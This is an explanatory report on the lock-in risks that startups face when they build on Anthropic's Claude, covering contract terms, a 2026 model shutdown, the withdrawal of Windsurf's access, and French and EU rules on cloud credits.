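Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, a Fortune article about the prospectus. Kahn reports that much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment. As of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, only about four months of revenue at the rate of the first half of the year.

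Anthropic is trying to change this for large customers. Kahn reports that it increasingly offers them cheaper tokens in return for multi-year, non-cancellable contracts with a minimum spend. A startup should be careful about accepting such a deal when its credits run out, because the minimum would tie it to Claude much more firmly than the credits did.

Short contracts don't show that leaving is cheap, though. Farrell and Klemperer argue that lock-in is a problem because contracts often leave future prices open, so a customer who is legally free to leave may still find it too expensive. A prospectus also has to warn investors about risks, and losing customers is a serious risk for a company with Anthropic's computing commitments.

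However, Zapier polled 500 US executives about their AI suppliers in 2026 and found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main supplier shut off its service the next day. ITPro reports that 27% relied on AI suppliers for nearly all of their operations. 81% were at least slightly nervous about being locked into contracts, and 29% were very concerned.

Zapier sells automation software that connects different companies' products, so it benefits when executives worry about relying on one AI supplier. The poll also recorded executives' expectations rather than the effects of a real shutdown. It asked about AI suppliers in general, and the executives' companies may be very different from a five-person startup.

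The poll and the prospectus also describe different situations. A company that couldn't work the morning after a sudden shutdown might still be able to switch suppliers with a month's notice. The customer-service company, for example, might need 30 hours to check a new model before trusting it, which is easy to fit into a month but impossible overnight.

### The June 2026 interruption

Customers suddenly lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because of US export restrictions. The restrictions required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and Karstens told ITPro that switching them off for all users was the only way to comply in time.

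According to Karstens, teams that had planned for any model or supplier to disappear overnight "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble. This is one executive's impression, with no count of the companies in each group, but it fits the difference between companies that have tested a replacement and those that haven't.

The interruption was a milder test than the one in Zapier's poll, because Anthropic withdrew only its top models. A startup using Opus could carry on. One using Fable 5 could switch to a weaker Claude model without opening a new account, but it would have needed to check that its prompts still worked.

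Buying Claude through a second company would probably not have helped, since the models were off for all customers. A startup with both Anthropic and AWS credits has some protection if Anthropic's own API fails, but only a different model protects it if Claude becomes unavailable. The customer-service company could prepare for that by running its 300 questions through a rival model every few months. At $18 plus ten hours of checking, this is affordable for a company whose whole product depends on the answers.

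Credits make it tempting to skip this work, because Claude is free until the balance runs out and a second model costs money from the first request. A startup could pay for the tests with credits from another supplier, but the tests would still take time.

### When Anthropic competes with its customers

A startup that builds on Claude may also compete with Anthropic. Claude Code, for example, competes with coding tools that other companies have built on Claude. Those companies pay Anthropic for every request, while Anthropic can price its own tool without paying another company for the model.

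In June 2025, Varun Mohan, then chief executive of the coding tool Windsurf, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.x models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that sold access to Claude and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini.

Press reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan responded at a TechCrunch event that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships. The sale to OpenAI fell through, and another startup, Cognition, bought Windsurf, which regained full access to Claude.

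The case shows that Anthropic was able and willing to withdraw, within days, a model that a customer's product relied on. It doesn't prove that Anthropic was protecting Claude Code, because the customer's reported sale to OpenAI gave it another reason. A startup can't control whether a rival of Anthropic tries to buy it, but it can have another model ready before it starts talks with a rival.

Most members of Claude Startups are too small for Anthropic to treat as rivals, and Anthropic gains from their success. The risk of competition from Anthropic is greater for a startup whose product adds little to Claude, such as an app that only summarizes documents, because Anthropic can add the same function to its own apps. The customer-service company is safer if its value comes from its connections to clients' account systems and its knowledge of their refund rules, which would also remain useful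 if it switched to another model.

### What have regulators said about cloud credits?

Competition authorities have paid more attention to credits from cloud companies, a close precedent. France's Autorité de la concurrence discussed them in a June 2023 opinion. Its summary of the opinion, *Cloud computing*, recognizes that credits are useful to startups because they can help them avoid large early investments. But cloud companies were offering as much as $200,000 over two years, far more than an ordinary free trial, and the authority doubted that every provider could afford to match this.

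The authority saw a risk of lock-in because customers spend a lot of time and money building on one provider's systems and then have to pay again to move. It thought that clauses limiting customers' use of several providers could make this worse.

The comparison with Claude fits large grants better than small ones. The $1,000 credit is 0.5% of the sum that worried the French authority, while the $500,000 credit for a Y Combinator startup is two and a half times that sum. Switching cloud platforms can also be harder than switching models, because it may involve rewriting the code that uses a database and paying "egress fees" to transfer the data out.

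The 2023 opinion focused on cloud infrastructure and development platforms, and treated large language models as a future development. The authority returned to the subject in June 2024 with an opinion on generative AI. Its slides listed large cloud credits aimed at innovative startups among the ways the major cloud providers might lock in customers (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024). According to Mondaq's *Autorité de la concurrence opinion on generative AI*, it recommended that France's consumer and anti-fraud directorate monitor cloud credits in AI. The concern was still about credits from cloud companies, not from a model developer such as Anthropic.

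*What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector* (2025), from the European regulation research center CERRE, includes cloud credits among the lock-in risks for companies that need AI computing power. The UK competition authority, the CMA, attributes limits on customer choice to egress fees, technical barriers and Microsoft's software licensing in its *Actions on cloud and business software*, but doesn't include credits in that summary.

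### Does the French law cover Claude credits?

France passed a law in May 2024 that limits cloud credits, but it is unclear whether the law covers credits for AI models. Its text, published in a database of the European Commission, contains these rules:

- Cloud providers can give businesses credits only for a limited time.
- A government decree must set the maximum for each type of credit, up to one year including renewals.
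- Providers can't make credits conditional on the customer using them exclusively.
- A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €1 million, or €2 million if it does so again within two years.

The one-year maximum is stricter than the rule in an earlier draft. *Amendement n° CS949* (Le Hénanff, 2023) proposed the decree because credits vary so widely, but would have let the decree set conditions for renewing them. Under the final text, a provider can't renew a credit beyond one year.

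The time limits may not be in force yet. A tracker kept by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament, still listed the decree as pending in May 2025, six months after the government had planned to publish it. It is unclear whether the government has issued it since.

The law clearly applies to AWS Activate credits, including any that a French startup spends on Claude through Bedrock. For credits from Anthropic, the answer depends on whether the Claude API is a "cloud computing service". The law defines this as a digital service that gives customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources they can configure and scale with little effort. The definition does not mention AI models.

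The API could reasonably count as a cloud service under the law. Customers reach it over the internet, share Anthropic's computing capacity and can use more of it when they need it. But they are buying answers from a model and don't configure the computers it runs on. The law also describes a credit as usable across the provider's "different services", while Anthropic's startup credit works only on its API. French deputies aligned the definition of a cloud service with the EU's Data Act, according to committee minutes from the Assemblée nationale, so how regulators interpret that act may help settle the question.

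Even if the law applies, the October offer would need little change. The $1,000 credit lasts six months, and although startups must spend it on Anthropic's own API, the reported terms don't stop them from using other models. The free year of Claude Team might also count as a credit, since the law includes free quantities of a service. It would then be at the one-year maximum, so Anthropic couldn't renew it, and the decree could set a shorter limit. Google's credits for AI startups last up to two years, which would be too long for a French customer once the decree takes effect.
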